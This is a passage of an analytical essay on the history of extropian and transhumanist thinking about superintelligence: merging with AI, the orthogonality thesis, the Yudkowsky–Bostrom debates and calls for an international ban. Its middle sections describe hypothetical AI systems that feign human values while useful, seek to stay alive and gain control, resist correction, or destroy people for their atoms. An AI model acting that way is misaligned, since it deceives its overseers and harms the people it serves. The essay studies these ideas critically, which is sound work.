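*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the main case against expecting a slowdown, holding that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but self-improvement could still change models' abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. This middle position seems about right on present evidence. It also weakens the merging argument, which fails if AI improves faster than people do, even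 without an infinite Singularity.

### How fast people are moving

Brain implants are the most literal form of merging, and very few people have them. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, operated on its first patient in January 2024 and reported twelve patients by September 2025. The patients had severe paralysis and used the implant to move a cursor, play games and operate other devices by thought.

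The best results in speech came from a university trial reported in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers implanted 256 electrodes in a man who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease. When he tried to speak, software decoded the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and 97.5 per cent of the words were correct. He conversed at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the ordinary rate.

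This changed his life, but a healthy person with a telephone does better. These implants restore an ability that a patient has lost. None gives anyone a larger memory or a better understanding of physics, and nobody has a clear plan for one that would.

The obstacles More describes, such as regulators, cautious customers and slow organisations, hold back implants far more than software, which makes it harder for people to keep pace with AI by merging with machines. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, while an implant requires surgery and years of trials. The argument for merging therefore assumes that these obstacles will slow AI but not medicine.

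More now seems doubtful about medicine too. He told Prisco that everyone interested in the future should treat biostasis as a "Plan A" emergency fund, because biological breakthroughs might not arrive in time for their generation. That is sensible advice, but people can't keep pace with machines while they are frozen. Anyone revived would wake in a world that other minds had been running for some time, and would have to hope that those minds wanted them to catch up.

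One way to rescue the premise is to say that people have already merged with AI without surgery, since they use it all day. A programmer with several agents can do more than she could alone, but the agents are capable assistants, and her own part shrinks as they improve. If she ends up only approving work she can't follow, she no more has superhuman intelligence than a patient has the surgeon's skill.

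The other defense of this view is more promising. Superhuman AI might itself invent the enhancements, compressing decades of neuroscience into a few years, so that people could catch up even after a late start. But the machines would then come first, and whether anyone merged with them would depend on whether the machines, or the people who own them, still wanted it to happen. The extropians hoped nobody would have to rely on that.

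### Whether markets would spread it

Extropians usually answered worries about inequality by pointing to falling prices. In his 1998 comment, Anders Sandberg gave the example of the mobile phone, which Swedes called the yuppie's teddy bear when only the rich had one, but which became ordinary within a decade or so. Technologies seemed to him to be spreading faster and faster. He also thought that advanced groups would gain by trading with less advanced ones, and that open scientific publication would help the less advanced groups catch up.

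But Sandberg saw that how fast enhancements spread matters only relative to how fast new ones are invented. Suppose each new enhancement doubles what its user can do and takes ten years to reach everyone else. If a new one appears every ten years, the leaders are twice as capable as the rest. If one appears every year, they are ten doublings ahead, or about a thousand times as capable, even though every enhancement eventually reaches everybody. Phones didn't create such a gap because owning one did little to help anyone build the next.

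On the list, Hal Finney called the result "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together.

People also need money to buy enhancements, and most of them get it by working. David Wood, a British futurist who favours enhancement, argues in *Disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify, or enhance* (2024) that most people will be unable to compete with smart machines however hard they try, because the machines will be more creative and even more compassionate, and employers will prefer them for most tasks. If so, wages will fall just when people most need to pay for an upgrade. Sandberg's point about trade doesn't rule this out, because both sides can gain from a trade without the weaker side earning enough to live on, let alone pay for brain surgery.

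People might instead live on what they own, holding shares while machines did the work and buying enhancements with the dividends. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) grants that this may be the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but argues that it won't happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people start out owning everything. Owners who understand less and less of what their companies do must leave decisions to managers they can't check.

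Hanson's later forecast doesn't put enhanced people at the centre of the economy either. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he expected machine intelligence to bring a more dramatic change than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to the article's subtitle, billions of "brainy bugbots" stuffed into skyscrapers will do the knowledge work.

### Whether one AI could get far ahead

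Sandberg also asked what it would take for one group to dominate everyone through technology. Its technology would have to be practically impossible to stop or hide from. The group would need a large enough lead to prevent others from building anything similar, and a way to detect attempts. It would also have to be willing to use its power against rivals who might strike back in desperation. The United States could not do this even with nuclear weapons. Sandberg thought it unlikely that any group would dominate through superintelligence, because many would work on it at the same time and build early prototypes.

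Bostrom suspected otherwise, writing in his comment that there might not be several independent competing agents after the Singularity. Yudkowsky, then nineteen, said that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a machine with superhuman scientific abilities running within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. An hour would be too short for people to merge with machines.

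Sandberg's view has held up better so far, since several companies are still competing to build the most capable models. That could change if one company's AI took over its research before its rivals' AIs did, and a lead of a few months would then matter more than it does now.

But close competition between AI systems protects people only if people are among the competitors. Sandberg imagined rival groups of humans with better and better tools. If the tools compete with each other and their owners can no longer follow, a hundred evenly matched AIs may leave people as far behind as a single AI would, much as in Moravec's market.

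## The view that superhuman AI must be made safe before it is built

If people can't be sure of keeping up with the machines, their future depends on the machines' goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably done more than anyone else to make people worry about those goals, but at first he thought there was little anyone could usefully do about them. As a teenager on the Extropians list, he argued that people should quickly create a superhuman mind and let it decide what was worth doing, including what to do with humans.

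### The interim meaning of life

In *Sites*, a message he sent in November when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". He wanted readers to grasp how incomprehensible a mind smarter than ours would be. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The next month he explained that it was "interim" because he couldn't work out the real meaning of life and proposed to find it through the Singularity. He thought that any mind able to question all its goals would reason the same way.

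In 1996 he expected people to do well out of this, though it sounds like a pure growth-first view. That December he told the list that he was only still here "to serve humanity". His view had become harsher by 7 September 1998, when he wrote a message titled *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. In it he recalled having been sure that "the Powers" (Vinge's fictional minds immeasurably beyond the human) would be ethical, and having taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he now accepted that simple efficiency might require them to take people apart for their atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", given that every earlier generation had died too.

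In 2001 Fehlinger complained that Yudkowsky thought humanity's fate didn't matter. That was a fairly accurate description of how Yudkowsky had sounded in 1998, though his own wishes were never quite so indifferent. In December 1998 he said that he would personally like his grandparents to live to see the Singularity.

Alejandro Dubrovsky, another member, asked him for the chain of logic behind all this, and Yudkowsky (1998) set it out:

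1. Start with no goals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has value, or none has. If none has, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect a decision. One may act as if some goal has value, without knowing which.
3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out which goal that is, and it would then pursue it. Creating one is therefore worthwhile, whatever the goal turns out to be.

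The second step is sound arithmetic. If *p* is the probability that some goal has value, and an action *a* would be worth *V(a)* in that case, its expected value is

*p* × *V(a)* + (1 − *p*) × 0.

Changing *p* scales every option equally, so their order stays the same. The argument depends mainly on its third step, which claims that a superintelligence could discover the right values and that it would act on them. Yudkowsky called both claims very probable but said they were too complex to justify there. The argument does not mention people, who matter under it only if the right values turn out to include them.

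### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, criticized Yudkowsky's argument on 4 December 1998. Yudkowsky had assumed that nobody knows what objective morality is. Bostrom replied that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If we already know some simple moral truths, he argued, it is no longer clear that we should cause a Singularity no matter what. He felt pretty sure that we should wait a year if doing so would greatly improve the chance that everyone alive survived the Singularity.

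Yudkowsky replied that if it was right for living people to survive, the superintelligence would see this and be bound by it. He didn't care when the Singularity came, provided it came within a thousand years or so. He was in a hurry only because he feared that humanity would wipe itself out first. He also feared that our wish to survive was wrong, as the belief in a flat Earth had been.

Bostrom then argued that a clever enough mind might recognise good and bad without being motivated to act on that knowledge, which became the central point of the later debate. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

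On 6 December Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked how Bostrom would define "human", since an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He argued that any mistake in the starting values would either cancel out, in which case the AI would have found the right answer anyway, or grow with the AI's intelligence. He put the chance that coercing an AI would bring paradise where the alternative was extermination at 1 per cent, then divided it by a hundred because people who enhanced themselves would need the same restraints. He also thought that making sure the machines were kind to us was as immoral as torturing children to death.

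Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence could work out what we mean by words like "good" and how we intended them to apply. This removes the need to spell out every case, but it doesn't explain how to make the machine care about what we meant, and Bostrom had just distinguished caring from understanding. On 8 December the list member John Clark doubted that anyone could outwit a vastly cleverer mind. Bostrom replied that "if nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police", and that nobody would have to outwit a superintelligence whose designers had chosen its values wisely, because it wouldn't want to hurt us.

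### Den Otter, who wanted to go first

Bostrom argued from the interests of everyone alive, while a member who signed himself den Otter argued mostly from his own. Den Otter and Yudkowsky debated this for most of the day on 25 March 1999.

Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving AI around 2020, or in 2006 at best. He thought no human could become a Power until about 2040, because rebuilding a brain takes far better nanotechnology than destroying the world. He concluded that people couldn't be picky about which kind of Singularity they accepted.

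Den Otter would accept only a Singularity in which he became a Power, and he thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay any other kind. He thought nobody could predict a Power and everyone would be at its mercy, as they would be at God's if God existed. In the meantime he proposed moving to Mars. He didn't much care whether morality was objective, since he would ignore any morality that told him to die.

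Yudkowsky replied within four hours. He argued that if AI Powers were hostile, Powers that had once been human would almost certainly be hostile too, so only the first person to transcend would survive. An average person would then have one chance in six billion of surviving, and nobody would have better than one in a hundred, with everyone trying to sabotage everyone else. He thought it much more likely that AI Powers would be friendly and upgrade people gently. That evening he called whether the Powers would treat people well "a fifty-fifty coinflip", and thought good treatment ten times more likely than all the other happy outcomes combined.

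Michael Lorrey suggested using lie detectors to screen the first people to be uploaded and making them swear an oath of office. Den Otter thought the most dangerous people would pass, and that even the kindest person might become genocidal once transformed. He preferred a group of contributors who would pool their money and transcend at the same moment, so that none of them had to trust another. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't trust a human, but he would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, over himself, because he could see its source code.

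Yudkowsky was right that a plan to go first can't work for more than one person or one small club. But he never justified giving the good and bad outcomes even odds. Two outcomes shouldn't be treated as equally likely without a reason, and a mind could be indifferent to people in many more ways than it could be fond of them. No nanotechnological war had come by 2015, so the pressure that made him accept those odds was weaker than he thought. Den Otter's starting point has held up better than his plan. In a March 2000 thread titled "Otter vs. Yudkowsky", one of the two, almost certainly den Otter, argued that any superintelligence with a goal must stay alive to pursue it, and would therefore seek control over its surroundings and rank other intelligent beings by threat and benefit. Yudkowsky later made this argument part of his own case.

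### How he changed his mind

Meanwhile, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a new mailing list in April for "Singularitarians", people working to bring the Singularity about, and named the Extropians list as its original parent. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed an institution to pursue the same goal, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. The institute initially tried to build superhuman AI, though it later became best known for warning against it.

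Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001) falls halfway between the two positions. He wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical", and that this would show itself as kindness and love. He now thought superintelligences would probably be super-ethical, but considered it unknown whether they would be kind or loving. They might have no particular reason to be fond of us and might break us up for spare atoms. He still left room for the old view, because perhaps the machines would be right, and we would agree with them if we were clever enough to understand.

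By this time he had begun work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be good for people. In autobiographical posts in 2008, he wrote that he had come to it almost by accident. Around 2000 he thought there probably was an objective morality for a superintelligence to discover, but he wanted a precaution in case there was not. This required him to think in technical detail about how a machine gets its goals, and the more he did so, the less reason he saw to expect a good goal to arise by itself. For some time he kept the same plan but repeatedly changed his reasons for it.

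In the 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't said "Stop" in 2001, when he already knew about the problem. Part of the reason was loss of status, and part was his momentum towards a Singularity that had seemed right and necessary. Mostly, he thought, he had flinched from being unable to say he was ready to start coding. More fundamentally, he had not realised "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He compared himself to teenagers who know they are not indestructible but still don't wear seat belts.

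His old messages support this confession, though people who confess to an error often make it tidier than it was. In his 1998 posts he described his own death calmly and at length, but each time he added that the machines would have a good reason for it. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the series appeared, asked why he had ever believed in a single meaning of life that held for all intelligent beings. He had already explained in 1998 that he needed the assumption to debate morality rationally and saw no plausible or useful alternative.

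### Why intelligence does not bring good aims

Yudkowsky later condensed the argument that replaced his old view into a list of claims, and the economist Bryan Caplan replied to each one. Caplan (2016) quotes the first claim as "intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". Philosophers call this the *orthogonality thesis* because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes of a graph. The argument has the following steps.

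1. Intelligence, in the sense that makes a machine powerful, is skill at predicting what actions will lead to and choosing those that lead to a given end.
2. Prediction doesn't supply the end. A chemist who knows exactly what a compound does to the body can use that knowledge to cure people or to poison them.
3. A mind judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. If it wants only paperclips and learns that humans consider this worthless, it has learnt a fact about humans. Changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it won't. Greater intelligence makes it better at getting paperclips.
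4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, more energy and nobody interfering. A machine that makes paperclips needn't hate people to harm them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use.
5. Very few of the goals a mind could have involve the survival or happiness of people. Its makers must therefore give it the right one before it becomes too powerful to correct.

Whether Yudkowsky's earlier or later view is right depends on the third step. In 1998 he thought a superintelligence would find the correct values and adopt them. Bostrom had already pointed out that finding values is different from adopting them, and the third step explains why a superintelligence that found the correct values needn't adopt them. A moral realist can resist this step by holding that anyone who truly understands a moral fact is moved by it, a view called *moral internalism*. Yudkowsky rejects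 this view outright in his list. The existence of clever, wicked people is some evidence against internalism, but a defender can reply that such people never fully understood the moral facts.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He was unsure about the other phrases in Yudkowsky's first claim and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. They are not quite the same, because the claim that a machine won't be nice by default is about what engineers are likely to build, and this doesn't follow from the thesis that a machine *can* have any goal. To show that a dangerous goal is likely, one also needs the fifth step, which depends on how people actually build the machine.

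Ben Goertzel criticized this gap. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, but thought the Institute's "Scary Idea" went far beyond that. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but had not seen a clear logical argument for the idea anywhere, so he had to assemble one himself from scattered remarks. His complaint was fair, since the group prized rationality.

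The argument removes one premise from the growth-first view, that more intelligent minds will pursue better things. Anyone who welcomed successors because they would find and carry out the purpose of existence, as the young Yudkowsky did, no longer has that reason to welcome them. The argument doesn't affect someone who values intelligence for its own sake, whatever it does, but that person has to be equally pleased by a galaxy of brilliant machines making paperclips.

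### Bostrom keeps the posthuman goal

Bostrom never had to reverse his position. More thanked him in version 3.0 of the Principles, and in the same year Bostrom wrote an introduction, *What is Transhumanism?*, in which he rejected the assumption that the human condition is constant. In "Transhumanist Values", an essay of the early 2000s, he described the core value as having the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms. He thought humans may be no more able to appreciate what a posthuman could enjoy than chimpanzees are to appreciate philosophy. But he named three conditions for exploring these realms: global security, technological progress, and wide access so that everyone might have the chance.

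He put security first because some disasters would make the other two permanently impossible. In a 2002 paper he classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An *existential risk* affects everyone and is terminal. He defined it as one that threatens either to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or to limit its potential permanently and drastically.

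The second half of that definition is as extropian as anything More wrote. It implies that humanity would suffer an existential disaster if it lived on for ever in comfort but never became posthuman. Bostrom also counted as existential disasters futures in which posthumans exist but realise only a narrow part of what was possible, or slowly lose everything worth having. He could therefore use the posthuman future as a reason not to rush to build superintelligence, since extinction or a badly designed superintelligence would forfeit all of that future and a delay only some years of it.

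Bostrom gives more weight to people now living than the young Yudkowsky did, but not because he puts individual people first. He defines an existential disaster by the loss of intelligent life's potential, so one that killed most people but let civilisation recover would not count. He also included saving lives, through research on ageing and through cryonics, among the aims of transhumanists, so his values are broader than this definition.

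In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom restated what he had told the list in 1998. A superintelligence might surpass us in moral thinking, since ethics is partly a matter of knowledge. But its designers would choose its original motivations, and it was crucial that these be friendly to humans because the superintelligence might become unstoppable. He also asked whether to speed up or slow down its development.

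### From Friendly AI to a ban

Yudkowsky's Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed its purpose as his views changed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that it aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. For years the Institute hoped to work out mathematically how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone else built it.

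By 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer expected superhuman AI to be made safe before it was built. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods will kill everybody. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, but they don't write its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals it has. The book compares this with evolution, which shaped human beings to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness. That taste was a good enough guide to calories until people learned to make artificially sweetened soda.

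This is their answer to anyone who hopes that a machine trained on human writing will have roughly human values. The machine might imitate those values while doing so is useful to it, and still pursue different goals once it has other options. The comparison with evolution shows how this can happen. It less clearly shows that it must, because developers can to some extent inspect their systems and correct them partway through, which evolution could not do.

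In 1999, Yudkowsky trusted the machine Elisson mainly because he could read its source code. By January 2026, he feared AI because he could not see how it worked. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that he called current language models "black boxes" on a panel that month. He still thought, as he had when he objected to Bostrom in 1998, that people who tried to write down good values would probably get them wrong. But he no longer believed that a superintelligence would correct the mistake.

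The book therefore calls for a treaty under which governments would stop the race to superhuman AI everywhere, put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, and enforce these rules against any country that refused, by military force if necessary. It suggests a low threshold for monitoring, around eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

### Whether this betrays an open society

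Version 2.6 of More's text gives extropians an objection to such a treaty. More rejected rule by self-described experts because he thought an economy or a society too complicated for any group to understand, let alone run. He added that central command shuts out dissent and exploration. An authority that licensed computing would have to judge which experiments were safe without the knowledge to do so, and rulers have seldom given up such power. Den Otter had asked Lorrey who decides what is ethical, and that question applies to inspectors as well as lie detectors.

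Yudkowsky once shared some of these fears. On 7 December 1998 he wrote that slowing progress would get everyone killed and that coercing the Singularity "will put us in hell". In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long.

Yudkowsky's later argument supplies a reply. Unplanned orders improve by trial and error, as when one company fails and its rivals learn why. The freedom More defended is valuable partly because people can survive their mistakes. But if the first serious failure of a superhuman AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky can also say that the treaty restricts one technology and leaves people free to remake their own bodies. In 1998 he thought that controlling AI would require a ban on enhancing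 human intelligence, but he now hopes that enhanced people might solve the problem.

From 2003, More's Principles made an exception allowing coercion for self-protection, which supports this view. Building a machine that may kill one's neighbours is like altering one's gut bacteria and letting them spread, because both endanger other people. The neighbours' objection doesn't depend on any theory of the common good.

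Bostrom went further than an emergency ban. In his 2004 paper on human evolution, he argued that competition could be kept from eliminating the kinds of being he valued only by a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a government. That is nearly the opposite of More's spontaneous order. But Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters had included a repressive global regime and a misguided world government that stops technological progress. He therefore shared the extropians' fear of such a power, and had to judge whether it or unchecked competition was the greater danger.

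Enforcement makes the choice harder. In the comments on a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader predicted that the United States and China would both sign a treaty and both build hidden data centres. Another thought they could hardly hide anything that large from each other's secret services, even before inspectors arrived, and quoted Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that nuclear powers should run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent extinction by AI. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can accept that risk and still call it self-protection, but if the chance is one in a hundred, the same policy looks like the kind of coercion More had in mind. His exception doesn't specify how likely extinction must be for the policy to count as self-protection.

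## The view that extropianism was always a plan to replace humanity

Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superhuman AI, and Verdon wants companies to build it as fast as they can. Some critics think this disagreement matters less than the wish they see in both men for something better than human beings. They say both inherited it from the extropians, who had taken it from the eugenicists of the early twentieth century.

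### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, made this case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mainly means Ben Goertzel's hope that future minds will spread through space and re-engineer it. The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and its advice on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited money, and longtermists hold that the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today.

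In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres said they needed the acronym because the same people kept turning up in the movements it covers. Bostrom, for example, had taken part in the extropian movement, worked closely with Goertzel, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

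Gebru and Torres argue in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They trace the descent from early eugenicists, who tried to change whole populations by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and others to have fewer. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, hoped the species would go beyond its present limits. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a method that was faster than breeding and that individuals could choose for themselves. Torres calls this the second wave of eugenics, and thinks modern transhumanism began in the late 1980s when Huxley's idea was combined with the new methods. The extropians were its first organised movement. Goertzel,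 who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", had links to them and wanted to build minds he called transhuman.

The two critics use this history to explain why AI companies treat superhuman AI as an obvious goal. In their abstract, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly safety-test one as undefined as AGI. If so, the reason for building it must come from outside ordinary engineering.

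In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview for the magazine Mindplex, Sirius (2023) pressed Torres on how much the ideology explains. Torres did not think it drove AI in general, and named profit as the other cause of the race to AGI. But Torres asked why DeepMind was founded, and said that its co-founder Demis Hassabis had attended many transhumanist conferences and that another founder, Shane Legg, had spoken at the Singularity Summit and received money from the Canadian Singularity Institute.

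This is the strongest part of the argument. People who start a laboratory years before it could make money usually have some other reason, and these founders had heard one at conferences that grew out of the extropian scene. The explanation weakens as money comes in, because a company can join the race to keep up with a rival, whatever its leaders think about posthumans.

### Becker and endless growth

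The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as a physicist, was more concerned with whether these ideas could come true than with where they came from. His *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks the hope of unlimited growth, superintelligence and settlement in space. *The penalty of Adams*, a thoroughly hostile review by the astronomer Ćirković (2026), quotes Becker's statement that "We are not leaving Earth". Becker thought that humanity's greatest problems were social and that more technology was unlikely to solve them. Even if an asteroid like the one that hit 66 million years ago were coming, he would rather stay on Earth, where everyone would probably die, than move to a Mars base, where everyone would certainly die without supplies from Earth.

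Energy use cannot keep growing at 2 per cent a year forever. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. At that growth rate, energy use would double every 35 years and match the Sun's whole output after 44 doublings, or about 1,500 years. Another 37 doublings, about 1,300 years, would bring it to the output of a hundred billion stars. But the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of those stars in that time.

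More partly answers this. He dropped energy from his definition of extropy in 1998, and his newsletter has carried pieces on the "dematerialization" of the economy, meaning growth that needs less material, and on what he considers the fatal flaws in Malthusian thinking. An economy can produce more value with less steel, but intelligence needs matter too, and nothing that takes up room can literally grow "without bound". Moravec's 10³⁰ simulated cities are a ceiling for the solar system, and a single city that doubled every 35 years would reach it after a hundred doublings, or 3,500 years.

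The ceiling on growth matters much less to someone who wants to live for a thousand years than to someone who wants intelligence to fill the galaxy. But it should still worry the person who wants a long life, because people and machines can both have more only while the total grows. After that, whatever the machines gain, someone else must lose, and people are in the position Moravec described, with expensive bodies and little to sell.

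Ćirković accused Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it, and by saying that we will never leave Earth while warning that space settlement will drain money from better causes. The claims about space are consistent, since failed projects still cost money. The claims about AI are also consistent if the regulation is meant to limit the damage companies do while trying to build superintelligence. Becker would contradict himself only if he wanted protection from the superintelligence itself.

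The arguments in Becker's book and the TESCREAL paper don't require that anyone planned to get rid of people. The stronger accusation that there was such a plan depends on three narrower ones, which can be true or false separately: that extropians despised the people now alive, that they carried on eugenics, and that they wanted a future for the rich.

### Contempt for the people now alive

Some of the rhetoric is damning. Singularity Weblog's *Transhumanist Philosopher Max More* reproduces a passage in which More called on people to blast out of their old forms, their weakness and their mortality, and declared, "The future belongs to posthumanity." Version 3.0 of the Principles calls humanity a transitory stage. The worst remark is Moravec's. In the 1993 exchange that Goertzel quoted, Mark Dery said that he would not compare people at the bottom of the social ladder with failed strains of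 reptile, and Moravec answered, "But I would."

Moravec's remark is about actual people, while More's passage is about their condition, and the two are easy to confuse. More objected to ageing, ignorance and weakness, which doesn't imply contempt for the people who suffer from them. Version 3.0 tells extropians to affirm their current worth while they improve, to be benevolent and to respect other people's purposes. More also wrote that anybody may decide to stay the same, which is hard to explain if contempt was official doctrine. Still, the Institute invited Moravec to give its first keynote speech the year after that exchange, when a benevolent movement might have asked him to explain his remark.

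More has been answering this sort of charge for a long time. In *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag*, More (2000) complained to the list that the web magazine Feed had held his reply to the critic Erik Davis for four months and then cut most of it. In 2012 he still had to deny that transhumanists hate their bodies. On 3 September 2025 he published "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", whose subtitle describes it as a reply to the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, not to Gebru, Torres or Becker. Kheriaty had told Taibbi that transhumanism starts with existing medical interventions and goes on to gene editing for radical life extension and other attempts to remake human nature.

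More could accept nearly all of that as a description. He had written that he saw no reason to preserve human nature as such. He and his critics disagree over whether changing human nature is something one does for people or to them. He also has opponents on the other side. In September 2024 he wrote "The Voice of the Void", about what he called the far end of "the human-hating spectrum".

Ćirković's defence starts from the same contrast. He also argued against the critic Adam Kirsch, who in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) paired transhumanists with "Anthropocene antihumanists", people who think the planet would be better off without us. Kirsch thought that both wanted "a world without us" and might even join forces. Ćirković called this a false symmetry. He argued that extinction ends all further choices, whereas becoming something else leaves them open, and that a person who wants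 to add to human capacities doesn't share a goal with one who wants them gone.

He supported this with examples from biology. Eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, did not wipe out bacteria, and birds flourished alongside mammals. A new form of life can arise without the old one dying out, so people who call AI the next step in evolution are not necessarily predicting our extinction.

This is a fair point against anyone who thinks replacement is inevitable, but his examples favor his case. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells partly because the two live in very different ways. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, are a closer comparison. They lived much as our ancestors did, and all of them are extinct. Moravec's robots would compete with us for the same matter and energy.

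Ćirković also conceded more to the critics than he seems to have noticed. He wrote that a future without beings of our physical make-up could still have our values. He also quoted Hanson's argument that AIs are literally our descendants, so fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. This is Hal Finney's argument about the children of the mind, and it has the same weakness. Someone who wants to go on living doesn't care whether resisting replacement is an evolutionary mistake. Ćirković showed that transhumanists need not hate humanity, but humanity could still be replaced by heirs who think well of it.

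### A eugenic inheritance

The strongest evidence for this view is a set of messages sent to the Extropians list in 1996. According to Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, the paper cites messages in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and others whose writers worried that the media would brand transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." Bostrom wrote one of the messages ranking races by intelligence, which Torres discusses in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. He wrote in it that such bluntness "would be appreciated by me and many other persons on this list", though it might be badly received elsewhere. He apologised for the message in 2023.

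Bostrom was guessing at what other members would welcome, but he knew them, and the fear of being branded is a fear of publicity rather than of being wrong. Gebru and Torres also point to his 2002 paper on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the old worry that less intelligent people are having more children. Bostrom thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant before it mattered, but it is still strange to list it with nuclear war.

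The eugenics movement coerced people, through sterilisation and worse, and treated some as worth less than others because of their supposed hereditary quality. More's Principles rule out coercion, including coercion for the good of the whole, which was the eugenicists' excuse. The text is weaker on whether some people are worth less than others. It puts intelligence first in its definition of extropy, and More's later remarks about "levels" of personhood leave room for ranking. However, his letter to Mother Nature lists xenophobia among the faults he wanted people to cure.

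Torres called transhumanism a "liberal" eugenics and said there were good arguments that it would turn out illiberal in practice. That could happen through the job market. If employers come to expect enhanced memories, someone who legally refuses the treatment will be unable to find work. More's right to stay the same would survive, but few could afford to use it. A ban on coercion wouldn't prevent this pressure, because no particular person applies it.

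Children are the harder case because parents who edit an embryo are transforming someone else, who can't consent, rather than themselves. The extropian rule about accepting the results of one's own experiments doesn't cover the child. Torres told Sirius that such editing might be permissible to prevent horrific diseases, and objected mainly to going from there to enhancement. So the critic is open to some interventions on people who can't consent, while the extropian principle of self-direction, taken strictly, doesn't justify any.

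Huxley is an odd ancestor for a plan to replace humanity. In the passage that Gebru and Torres quote, he hoped that the human species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The old eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock, which required humans to go on existing. The evidence from the list may justify the charge of eugenics, but that charge concerns which people extropians valued, and it doesn't show that they wanted there to be no people.

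### A future for the wealthy

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL paper, makes a version of this objection, arguing that the bundle's promises to liberate all of humanity rest on a conception of the human being that leaves out Black and marginalised people. A simpler version applies to Version 2.6 of the Principles, which offered no way of sharing out the future except the market and listed democracy with feudalism among the things society was leaving behind. A friend of Goertzel's joked about letting people suffocate if they couldn't pay for air.

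James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, wrote that European sympathisers were much less enthralled than the Americans by "anarcho-capitalist orthodoxy". He quoted one who was pleased to have met a socialist at a European conference and thought it made for better discussions than the mailing list did. In January 2002 Max More protested that Hughes's essay was still "slanted for obvious purposes", even after Hughes had removed several errors. More had some right to be annoyed, because by then he had taken the market out of the essentials, though he had not changed who was on the list.

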